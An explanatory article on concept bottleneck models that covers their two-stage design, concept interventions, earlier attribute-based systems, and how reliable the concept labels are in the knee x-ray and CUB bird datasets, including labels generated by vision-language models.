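# Concept bottleneck models trained on labelled concepts, and how they compare with black-box models

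## What is a concept bottleneck model?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that reaches its answer in two steps. It first scores an input on a fixed list of properties that people have named, such as "bone spur" in a knee x-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes the answer from those scores alone. The properties are called concepts, and the short list of scores is called the bottleneck because all the information the model uses from the input must pass through it.

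*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and motivated it with the example of a radiologist using a model that grades knee arthritis. She may want to know whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had found no bone spur in the image. An ordinary image classifier gives her no straightforward way to find out, because its developers train it end to end, from pixels to grade, without assigning any part of it to bone spurs. A concept bottleneck model has a number labelled for bone spurs, which she can change to see whether the grade changes.

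The idea of a concept bottleneck model is older than the name. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that the term covers a longer line of attribute-based methods, whose early versions needed concept annotations for every example. Many recent variants avoid that labelling work by using models trained on paired images and text. The fully supervised form still depends on people's labels, but it is also the form in which a concept score's meaning can be checked most easily, because the score can be compared with those labels.

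### The two halves of the model

Write x for the input, c for its list of k concept values and y for the answer. The training data consist of triples (x, c, y): an x-ray, the findings that radiologists recorded for it, and the grade they gave it. The concept predictor g maps the input to k scores, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those scores to a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole model is therefore

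ŷ = f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues train g so that its first output predicts the first concept, its second output the second, and so on. Almost any end-to-end network can be turned into a concept bottleneck model. The developer resizes one of its layers to k units and adds a penalty for each unit that differs from its concept label. Developers can train the model's two halves separately, one after the other, or together, and the choice affects both accuracy and how well the model responds to corrections.

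A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels only during training. Once trained, it takes only x as input and predicts the concepts itself. Whoever builds the model must therefore have the training data labelled, but the radiologist who uses it need not label anything. She can still overrule a concept score if she disagrees with it.

Studies of concept bottleneck models commonly report two measurements. Task accuracy is how well f(g(x)) predicts y, and concept accuracy is how well g(x) predicts c, averaged over the concepts. Task accuracy is usually compared with that of a black-box baseline, a comparable network trained from x to y with no concept labels. Koh and colleagues call this baseline the standard model. In their main comparison, it keeps the narrow layer of k units and lacks only the concept penalty. They also trained a version without that layer, because black boxes do not normally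 have one.

By construction, ŷ depends on x only through ĉ. Whether this restriction is sensible depends on the data. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states the implicit assumption that the input holds no further information about the answer once the concepts are known (y ⊥ x | c). This is fairly plausible for knee grading, since radiologists use the concepts when they assign the grade. It is much less obvious for telling 200 species of bird apart by a list of attributes. Where the assumption fails, the concepts don't fully determine the answer, even when they are known perfectly.

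### One knee x-ray, from pixels to grade

The x-rays in Koh and colleagues' study come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which compiles images and clinical data on people at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The models predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that radiologists assign by eye. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* defines grade 2 as definite bone spurs and possibly a narrowed joint space, grade 3 as moderate narrowing and some sclerosis (hardening of the bone), and grade 4 as large spurs, marked narrowing and severe sclerosis. Koh and colleagues merged the lowest two of the five grades, so their scale runs from 0 to 3.

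An image enters the model as 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 numbers. The concept predictor reduces these to ten numbers. It is a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network that was already trained on everyday photographs before the researchers partly retrained it on knee images. Four of the ten numbers are scores for bone spurs on the thigh bone and shin bone, at the inner and outer sides of the knee. Four are scores for sclerosis at the same places, and two are scores for narrowing of the joint space on each side. A small three-layer network, the label predictor, turns the ten numbers into one grade.

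Suppose the model predicts a grade of 2.7, with high scores for a spur on the inner shin bone and for narrowing on the inner side, and unremarkable scores elsewhere. The radiologist compares the ten scores with the film and sees that the supposed spur is an imaging artefact. She replaces that score with the value for "no spur", and the label predictor recomputes the grade from the new value and the other nine scores. The concept predictor does not run again. If the grade drops to 1.5, the prediction of severe arthritis depended on the spur. If it stays near 2.7, the other scores were enough to support it.

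Such a replacement is called an intervention. In experiments, researchers usually replace the predicted value with the true one from the dataset's labels, which stand in for a human expert. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier that scores an image 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" and 0.8 for "claws", and predicts a T-Rex. When a user sets "two-legged" to zero, the prediction changes to a cat.

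The user can see which concept scores went into the answer, but not how the concept predictor got them from the pixels, which is as obscure as in any other deep network. The step from scores to answer may also be obscure. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish a prediction that rests only on interpretable quantities from one that combines them by an interpretable rule. Koh and colleagues' bird model has both properties in principle, because its label predictor is a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each species. Their knee model has only the first, so a user has to change concept values and watch the result to learn how the model combines them.

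### Three designs that resemble it

A network can be trained on concept labels without having a bottleneck. A multitask network computes shared internal layers from the input, then uses them to predict the concepts and the answer separately (c ← x → y). Its output can look just like that of a concept bottleneck model, with "bone spur: present" next to the grade "severe". But if a radiologist changes the spur prediction, the grade stays the same, because it is computed from the shared layers, which still contain any evidence of a spur from the image. Koh and colleagues trained such networks and found their task accuracy comparable, but left them out of the rest of the study because correcting a concept does not affect the answer.

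A network with a side channel is closer to the bottleneck design. Its label predictor receives the concept scores plus other information that the network computes from the input, which can supply what an incomplete concept list leaves out. Changing a concept score now affects the answer, but it is hard to predict by how much, because the side channel may carry evidence of the same concept. When the radiologist deletes the spur from the scores, for example, evidence of it can still reach the label predictor through the side channel. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that correcting a concept usually leaves the side channel unchanged. They instead model the concepts and the side channel as jointly distributed variables, so that correcting a concept also shifts whatever in the side channel is correlated with it.

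Debot and Marra measure how heavily such networks rely on the side channel by cutting it off from the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Networks trained purely for accuracy did badly on this measure. They relied on the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient for the task, which suggests that incomplete concepts are not the only reason a network will use one. When the researchers penalised this reliance in training, the networks responded more strongly to corrected concepts. Havasi and colleagues report a design that restricts the concepts to yes-or-no values and adds a side channel without weakening interventions. A side channel therefore does not necessarily weaken the effect of a correction, but the architecture no longer guarantees that effect, so it has to be measured.

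The remaining alternative is to fit a linear probe to a black-box model that has already been trained. The probe is a linear model that predicts a concept, such as bone spurs, from the network's internal activations. If it predicts the concept well, the activations contain information about it, but the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Belinkov, cautions that what one can infer from a successful probe is less obvious than it seems.

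Changing a concept through a probe is harder still. Say the probe computes a spur score as a weighted sum of several hundred activations. Infinitely many settings of those activations give the score "no spur", and they differ in everything else they encode. Koh and colleagues objected that nobody knows which setting alters the spur alone. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried the natural answer, which is to pick the nearest one. Given activations z, a probe q and the desired concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

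λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L penalises disagreement with the desired concepts, d is the distance from the original activations, and λ sets the balance between the two. The rest of the network then computes its answer from z′.

This worked to a degree on photographs of animals, where correct concept values improved the predictions of an unmodified black box, but it did not work on chest x-rays. After the researchers fine-tuned the later layers of the network to respond to such edits, the black boxes gained more from interventions on chest x-rays than concept bottleneck models did. I think this qualifies the original argument, because it means that interventions can also be useful in models without a bottleneck.

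However, this responsiveness required extra training on concept labels, and each edit requires a search through a fitted probe, whereas editing a bottleneck model means changing only one number.

### What an intervention changes

An intervention changes a value inside the model, not the knee itself, and does not show what would happen if someone changed the knee. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient would then leave the disease unchanged, but a model could still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score could still improve the prediction. Concepts only have to be informative about the answer, even if they don't cause it. Bone spurs, for example, are not quite a cause of the grade, because they are part of its definition.

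Users can easily mistake a change in the model's prediction for an effect in the world. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Someone who lowers the cough score and sees the predicted risk fall might conclude that suppressing a cough protects against cancer. De Felice and colleagues regard this as a defect of the standard design and propose arranging the concepts in a causal graph. Their criticism seems fair when someone uses a concept bottleneck model for treatment advice. It applies less to the narrower use that Koh and colleagues had in mind, where an expert corrects a mistaken reading of an image.

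Properties in the world also tend to change together, whereas a standard bottleneck model changes only the score that the user edits. Marcou and colleagues give the example of a bird's breast colour and underparts colour, which are strongly dependent. A user who corrects one may have to correct the other by hand, and until then the label predictor uses a combination that few real birds have.

### Two claims to test

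The case for these models rests on a claim about accuracy and a claim about meaning. The accuracy claim is that a model can predict from a short list of human concepts alone and still do about as well as the black-box baseline. Koh and colleagues reported this result on knee X-rays and bird photos, contrary to a common view that using interpretable concepts reduces accuracy. Five years later, Debot and Marra described early concept bottleneck models as significantly less accurate than black boxes, and they consider an accuracy gap inevitable wherever the concepts are incomplete.

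The meaning claim is that each score tracks the property in its name. Koh and colleagues accept that interventions are only as valid as the match between predicted and true concepts, which they estimate by concept accuracy on held-out data. They add in a footnote that a skewed test set could let a model reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, develop this concern for CUB, the set of bird photographs on which researchers most often test these models. The label predictor might use information that the concepts do not express, such as small differences in a score. Or the score for "curved beak" might come from cues to the species elsewhere in the image. In that case the label predictor has learned to treat the score as evidence of species, and a person who corrects it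 by looking at the beak supplies a value with a different meaning from the one the predictor learned.

The two claims can conflict. If the concepts omit something that the answer depends on, a model whose scores carry only what the concepts express must lose accuracy. A model that loses none must be carrying the missing information in its scores. High task accuracy can therefore be evidence against the claim about meaning, depending on how much the concept labels themselves reveal about the answer.

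## How did concept bottlenecks begin, and why were they set aside?

Two computer-vision systems from 2009 already had the two-step design. One judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and the other recognised kinds of animal that were missing from its training photographs. Neural networks trained end to end soon overtook both systems.

### Faces described by 65 attributes

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) noticed that existing face verification programs made mistakes that looked avoidable, such as confusing men with women or young people with old. A program that estimated sex and age explicitly might not make them. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, they tested their system on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people with widely varying poses and lighting.

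Their system starts with low-level measurements, such as colour intensities and edge strengths, from regions of the face that the researchers marked out by hand. For each of 65 attributes, a search picks at most six types of measurement. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of examples, then learns to detect the attribute from these measurements. The attributes include "mustache", "senior" and "round jaw", and a few properties of the photograph itself, such as "blurry". The 65 outputs correspond to the concept scores ĉ. To compare two faces, the system computes the difference and product of their scores on each attribute, and a final support vector machine uses these numbers to classify the pair as "same person" or "different people".

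Three online workers labelled each image, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed. This gave them over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000. The accuracy of the resulting attribute classifiers varied a lot. On held-out images, the "smiling" classifier was right 95% of the time and the "wavy hair" classifier only 64%.

Some features of a face have no convenient name, so Kumar and colleagues also built "simile" classifiers, which recognise whether a feature such as the mouth looks like that of one of 60 reference people. These need no attribute labels, only photographs of known people. Accuracy in judging pairs was 83.6% with attributes alone, 84.1% with similes alone, and 85.3% with both. The combined system cut the error rate of the best earlier method by almost a third, from about 21.5% to 14.7%. Predicting from named traits was therefore the most accurate approach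 on this benchmark at the time, though people scored 99.2% on the same photographs.

The system was not quite a pure bottleneck, because its final classifier also received six numbers describing head pose and image quality, which Kumar and colleagues say helped slightly. But they gave the trait classifiers only the face, so that a score for "mustache" could not depend on the room behind the person. They hid the surroundings because, when the faces were blacked out, people still matched 94% of pairs correctly, presumably from cues such as a shared background.

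### Recognising unseen animals from a table

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009), Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling wanted to recognise classes for which they had no training images. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because it can only choose among the classes in its training data. So they described every class, with or without training images, using the same set of attributes.

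*A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), available from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, contains 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table with 85 attribute values for each kind. Cognitive scientists had compiled the table for earlier studies, so its values were not based on these photographs. All zebra images share one row, regardless of what each picture shows.

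A made-up table with three attributes is enough to show the method:

| Animal | Training photographs? | Stripes | Hooves | Lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seal | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whale | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leopard | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system trains one classifier per attribute on the photographed animals. It can learn stripes from tigers and hooves from horses. Given a picture of a zebra, the classifiers output probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.7 for hooves and 0.1 for living in water. The zebra row lists stripes, hooves and no water, so its score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.57. The leopard row gets 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.03, and the whale row gets 0.003. The system therefore labels the picture "zebra", although its training photographs included no zebras.

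The full rule also divides by how common each attribute value is among the training classes, so that a match on a rare attribute counts for more:

score(z) = ∏ₘ p(aₘ = aₘᶻ | x) / p(aₘᶻ),

where x is the image, z a candidate animal and aₘᶻ the table's value for its m-th attribute. Lampert and colleagues called this direct attribute prediction. In the terms used for concept bottleneck models, the attribute classifiers are the concept predictor, and the table takes the place of a trained label predictor. Adding a new animal requires only a new row.

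They also tried an indirect version, which first estimates how much the picture resembles each photographed animal and then infers the attributes from those animals' rows. According to Gao's course slides on the paper (2016), the direct method correctly identified 40.5% of images of unseen animals and the indirect method 27.8%, where guessing would have given 10%. An ordinary classifier reached 65.9%, but it needs labelled photographs of the animals it has to recognise. Its 25-point lead over the direct method therefore mostly reflects the difference between having photographs of a class and having only a description of it, and doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using concepts.

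This ability kept researchers interested in the idea after black boxes had become more accurate on ordinary tasks. Koh and colleagues note that bottleneck models were historically more popular when training examples were few, because shared concepts might carry over to new cases. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) provides later evidence of this advantage. With one training image per class, its concept bottlenecks were 11.7% more accurate than linear classifiers without concepts, and with more data the two were comparable. The concepts came from the language model GPT-3 rather than from human labellers, so the result supports the general idea more than the fully supervised form.

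The animal table also contained an early version of the problem that a concept's score may not measure that concept. Gao lists life habits and geographic information among the kinds of attribute, and uses "eats bamboo" as an example. Most photographs of a panda don't show what it eats. A classifier can still learn to predict "eats bamboo", but only from something else in the image, such as black and white fur or a forest background, so it may be right about every panda without detecting anything to do with eating.

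### Why end-to-end networks overtook them

Training an end-to-end network adjusts all its layers to reduce errors in the final answer, including the early layers that determine what is measured in the image. In Kumar and colleagues' system, only the last classifier was trained to match faces. The researchers had fixed the set of available low-level measurements in advance, and they trained each attribute classifier to predict its own attribute, whether or not that helped tell people apart. If the score for "wavy hair" was wrong a third of the time, the final classifier could give it less weight but could not make it more accurate.

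The list of traits was a separate limitation, because the final step could not use any difference between two people that the list didn't cover. Adding similes to the 65 attributes improved results, which suggests that the attributes alone missed some of these differences.

Koh and colleagues write that end-to-end networks soon became more accurate than both of the 2009 systems, which led people to see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretable concepts. Concept-based models kept this reputation for lower accuracy. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) call direct attribute prediction the only intelligible attribute model, but say it doesn't perform very well. In 2022, two years after Koh and colleagues' paper, Yang and colleagues still described concept bottleneck models as often less accurate than black boxes, and said this was partly why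 their adoption was limited.

But this history is only weak evidence that using named concepts lowers accuracy. The networks that outperformed the older systems dropped the named concepts and also replaced hand-designed measurements with learned ones, and either change could explain the gain. Isolating the effect of the concepts would require comparing a modern network that has them built in with a similar network that doesn't.

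### The return in deep networks

One of the first such comparisons came from medicine. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) built a system for three-dimensional scans of the retina. A first network converts the scan into a map of 15 kinds of region, covering normal anatomy, signs of disease and image artefacts. A second network receives only this map and recommends one of four levels of urgency for referral. The researchers trained the first network on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues by hand on only about three of the 128 slices. They trained the second on the first network's maps of 14,884 other scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions.

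On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they saw only the scans. The researchers then trained a network with the same architecture as their second stage to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so the human-readable middle step did not appear to reduce accuracy.

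The comparison is not perfectly even, since the two-stage system learned from the hand-drawn outlines and combined five copies of each of its two networks, while the end-to-end version combined five copies of one. A tissue map also retains far more information than a list of ten scores, because it keeps the shape, size and position of every region. Even so, De Fauw and colleagues caution that their map may lack information needed for other diagnoses, and they suggest adding channels to it.

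The split made the system easier to adapt to a new scanner than an end-to-end network would be. On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the original system was wrong 46.6% of the time because the first network mapped the unfamiliar images incorrectly. The researchers retrained that network with 152 additional hand-labelled scans. They left the second network unchanged because what it had learned about disease still applied once the maps were correct. The error rate on the new machine fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients, without any new referral labels.

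Bucher and colleagues used ordinary language as the intermediate step instead. Their system turns a photograph into a caption and ten question-and-answer pairs, then works from that text alone. It learned to write the text from the Visual Dialog dataset, which provides text in this format for every image. On image search, the text scored 79.9 on a measure of ranking quality, against 72.7 for a method using image features and 75.1 for one using image features and a caption. However, the researchers defined two images as similar if their human-written captions were similar, which favours a system that describes images in words.

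The generated text did worse than image features at recognising which of 80 kinds of object were present, with an average precision of 56.0% against 61.1%. When Bucher and colleagues replaced the generated text with the human annotations, precision rose to 72.2%. The loss therefore came from mistakes in generating the text, since text could hold enough information for the task. However, a middle layer made of text is a weak constraint here because it can state the answer outright. A good caption of a street scene will often contain the word "car", and after training on this task, 88% of the generated dialogues included the name of one of the object classes.

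Bucher and colleagues also tried correcting the text. They changed two answers about a photograph, turning zebras into cows and raising their number by one, and the search returned different images. In a separate test, people compared 1,000 photographs with their generated descriptions to find objects that the system would get wrong. Reading the bottleneck this way exposed 308 of 614 missed objects and 213 of 588 false ones, fewer than half of the errors overall.

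Other groups placed concepts inside networks more loosely. Losch and colleagues (2019) inserted a "semantic bottleneck" into a network that assigns every pixel of an image to a category. Marcos (2020) reports in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* that this barely reduced accuracy, but that the decoder after the bottleneck was so non-linear that its use of the concepts was hard to study. Chen and colleagues (2020) developed concept whitening, which aligns some of a layer's internal axes with chosen concepts and leaves the rest free to carry other information. Both groups took their concepts from auxiliary datasets, so the task's own images did not need concept labels. Yi and colleagues (2018) built a system that answers questions about a picture by first listing the objects in the scene with their properties, and then answering from the list.

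Koh and colleagues regard this earlier work as a set of tools built for particular tasks. They contributed a general recipe for converting an existing network, a comparison of three ways to train it, and a study of how accuracy changes when someone corrects the concepts. They call such correction previously unexplored, which overlooks the edited zebras that Bucher and colleagues had shown. But Bucher and colleagues gave only an example and did not measure whether corrections made answers more accurate. Koh and colleagues also made a like-for-like comparison with a black-box model, which had not been done for the 2009 systems.

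## Who supplies the concept labels, and how reliable are they?

Koh and colleagues used two datasets in their comparison. Radiologists labelled the knee x-rays, while paid online workers with no expertise in birds labelled the bird photographs. Neither group was labelling for a concept bottleneck model, and Koh and colleagues processed both sets of labels before training on them.

### Radiologists' readings of knees

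The OAI data contain 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Each observation is one knee at one visit, and the data cover a first visit and four yearly follow-ups. Koh and colleagues split the data by patient, so no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

The severity grade that the models are trained to predict is itself partly a matter of opinion. Two expert readers graded each x-ray, and a third stepped in if they disagreed about whether the grade was below 2, or about the direction in which it had changed between visits. If the third reader agreed with one of them, that grade stood. Otherwise, all three met to agree on a grade. For other disagreements, such as a 3 against a 4 at a single visit, the more senior reader's grade stood. *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis*, which uses the same grades, reports a kappa of 0.7 for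 agreement between readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The concept labels were checked less than the grade. Two readers assessed joint space narrowing, and a third looked only if they disagreed about its direction of change. One reader assessed everything else, so eight of the ten concepts in the model, the bone spurs and the sclerosis, have no second reading to compare with the first.

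Koh and colleagues then made three processing decisions that made the task easier for a bottleneck model. One was to drop eight of the 18 concepts the radiologists had assessed (four for cysts, two for calcium deposits in the cartilage and two for worn bone) because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The concept predictor had too few examples to learn these findings, and including them had made the predicted grades less accurate. Dropping them was sensible, but it means that task accuracy helped to decide which concepts the model has, and that a radiologist who sees a cyst cannot enter it into the model.

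Apart from joint space narrowing, the Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed the concepts only in people who had a grade of 2 or higher in at least one knee at some visit. Following an earlier analysis of the same data, Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero, meaning "absent". That is a reasonable guess for people without arthritis, but no one looked for the concepts in their images, so some of the concept labels come partly from the grade the model is trained to predict.

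The zeros also made most grade 0 x-rays indistinguishable from grade 1 x-rays by their concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades. This removed a distinction that the bottleneck model was bound to handle badly but that a black box might have learned from the pixels.

Radiologists grade knees using a checklist of concepts, so even without this processing, a good result on OAI would be weak evidence about tasks where experts have no such checklist.

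### From 312 bird attributes to 112

Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011) collected the CUB photographs from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. They took the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. There are 28 questions, such as the colour of the belly, and each possible answer counts as a yes-or-no attribute. This gives 312 attributes, 15 of them for belly colour. Five workers marked where the bird's parts were in each photograph, but only one answered the attribute questions. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels contain more errors and more personal judgement than species labels.

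Koh and colleagues ran into this problem. Some workers called a species' belly red, for instance, and others called it rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce the noise they took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked an attribute in more than half of a species' photographs, every photograph of that species gets it, and otherwise none does. Here is the vote for an invented species with five photographs:

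| Photograph | Black wing | Red belly | Rufous belly | Black crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, male | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, male | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, female | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, female | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, female, only the head visible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Label for all five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vote correctly keeps the label for black wings, although it also applies it to the fifth photograph, which doesn't show any. It drops the belly colour because the workers split between two words for it, and the black crown because only the males have one. In this example the final labels agree with the workers' answers in 13 of 20 cases.

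Koh and colleagues then removed every attribute that remained in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. These labels are class-level, like those in the 2009 animal table, where all zebras share a row. The OAI labels are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

### How well the species labels fit the photographs

Koh and colleagues knew that hidden parts, sex and age would produce exceptions, but considered the approximation mostly true. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level labels matched the original per-image labels for about 82% of image-concept pairs. The workers had also recorded how sure they were of their answers. Keeping only the answers marked with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, raised agreement only to about 84%, so the workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

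They identify three causes, all of which appear in the invented example. Some concepts are typical of a species but not visible in a particular photograph. Voting erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Workers also make mistakes, sometimes describing a tail when the photograph shows only a head. In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label was "absent".

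The 82% also looks better than it is, because most concepts are absent from most birds. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of CUB's concept labels are positive, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 80% of the time. Together, these figures give a rough estimate that when the class-level label for a concept is positive, the worker who looked at the photograph failed to mark that concept about three times in ten.

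Class-level labels also let the model predict concepts without detecting them in the photograph. All photographs of a species have the same 112 labels, so a model that recognises the species from the shape of the head can output that list every time, including the colour of legs hidden behind a branch. Its concept accuracy would be 100%. A model that reported only what each photograph shows would score lower, because the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

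Saralajew and colleagues put the concept accuracy of such a faithful model at about 82%, and argue that a model can score well above this only by predicting concepts from the species. Koh and colleagues' bird models score about 97%. The argument is a little too strong, since some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes that a careful model would not repeat. But even a careful model can't determine the colour of a leg from a picture that doesn't show it.

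Training on the per-image labels removes this shortcut but brings back the noise. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) illustrates this noise. In the study, 89 online workers, paid $9 to $10 an hour, answered all 28 questions about two photographs each, giving a probability for every answer they thought plausible. They put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and their most common answers were 0 and 100%. They rarely chose the obscure colour "buff", even where it was right. Trained models had got about half of the photographs wrong, so the sample may be harder than usual. The researchers judged the workers against averages over each species, as the nearest thing to the truth, which is an argument for voting.

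### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping concept labels before training. On CUB, task accuracy fell from 74.3% with the usual labels to 50.4% with 20% of them flipped, and to 4.0% with 40% flipped. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as corrupting both the concept and species labels.

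Average concept accuracy was still 85.4% when task accuracy had collapsed to 4.0%, but concept accuracy would not be much lower for a model that always answered "absent". The loss of accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With two fifths of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. The less accurate group also mattered most for telling species apart. In 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts all belonged to it.

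Models trained on a set of animal photographs were much more robust, losing about four points of task accuracy when a fifth of the labels were flipped. Changing the training method can also help. Park and colleagues recovered about four points on CUB at that noise level with a technique that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different training loss made models much more resistant when 10% to 40% of the labels were wrong.

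The 18% disagreement in CUB may lower task accuracy less than randomly flipping 18% of the labels would, as in these experiments. Random flips differ from one photograph to the next, whereas a vote makes the same mistake in every photograph of a species. If a species is wrongly labelled as having no black crown, a model can still recognise it from a consistent list of concepts. Such errors can leave task accuracy intact while changing what the concept scores mean.

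### Labels from machines

Labelling every example takes a lot of work. CUB's 28 questions about each of its 11,788 photographs require about 330,000 answers. Online workers are cheap enough to make this feasible. Kumar and colleagues collected face attributes in 2009 for about four cents per label. Radiologists cost more, and even the Osteoarthritis Initiative did not have all 18 concepts assessed for everyone. A developer who later adds a concept also has to have people label the whole training set for it.

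When no one has labelled the concepts, developers usually turn to a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get labels from one. A model such as CLIP turns the photograph and a phrase such as "black wing" into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between them becomes the concept score. A detector such as Grounding DINO finds the named concept and draws a box around it. The developer can also ask a model that answers questions whether the concept is present. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses this third method on grids of 25 images at a time. It labels only some of the images for each concept, and spreads those images across the classes so that the concept does not become tied to a few classes.

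In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared machine-generated labels with existing reference labels on three datasets. These were Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes, with 42 concepts such as colours and shapes), CelebA (celebrity faces, with 39 concepts) and CUB (112 concepts). All the methods used the same list of concepts, so that differences would come from the labels. The first number in the table is precision, roughly the share of the machine's labels that the reference labels confirm. The second is recall, the share of the reference labels that the machine reproduces.

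| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that these synthetic scenes look too unlike the photographs the models were trained on, since their training data must have included ordinary colours and shapes. They also chose fairly small models and expect larger ones to do better, though with more computation. The results therefore don't show how well the best models of late 2026 could do.

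Grounding DINO's result on CUB looks excellent, but it is surprising if the reference labels are the usual class-level ones. People who looked at the photographs agreed with those labels only 82% of the time, and much less often on the concepts marked present. A detector that relied only on the image should also have disagreed with the labels when a bird's legs or crown weren't visible. Perhaps Grounding DINO's labels also reflect what is typical of the species.

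Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the machine-made labels. On CUB, a model that learned its concepts from CLIP had a task score (F1, which combines precision and recall) of 0.68, against 0.69 for a standard concept bottleneck model trained on the reference labels. Its concept score, measured as the area under the ROC curve, was only 0.25, against 0.91 for the standard model. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, so 0.25 is suspiciously low. The group's 2026 paper gives 0.45 for the same design, still no better than guessing. The size of the gap differs between the two papers, but in both, the model that learned from CLIP predicts the species about as well as the fully supervised one, even though its concept predictions are close to useless.

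### A few hundred labels from people

*Concepts Worth Having* presents a compromise in which people label a few examples and a vision model helps spread those labels to the rest. An image model first turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings. For each concept, a Gaussian process then predicts the value for a new image from the nearest labelled images. This statistical method also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high when no labelled image is close by. The last step trains a linear label predictor on the full training set, which needs only task labels.

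Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled images and added 60 more in each of five rounds, reaching 340. After the first round of labels, the method selected only the concepts with the least certain predictions for labelling. They added a fourth dataset, of skin lesions, where the concepts are seven lesion types and the task is to tell malignant from benign. The table gives concept F1 scores on each dataset. The last column uses CLIP's embeddings.

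| Dataset (share of training images labelled) | Standard model, all labels | Standard model, 340 images | Best model with machine labels | New method, 340 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (0.71%) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (1.4%) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Skin lesions (4.8%) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| CUB (7.0%) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

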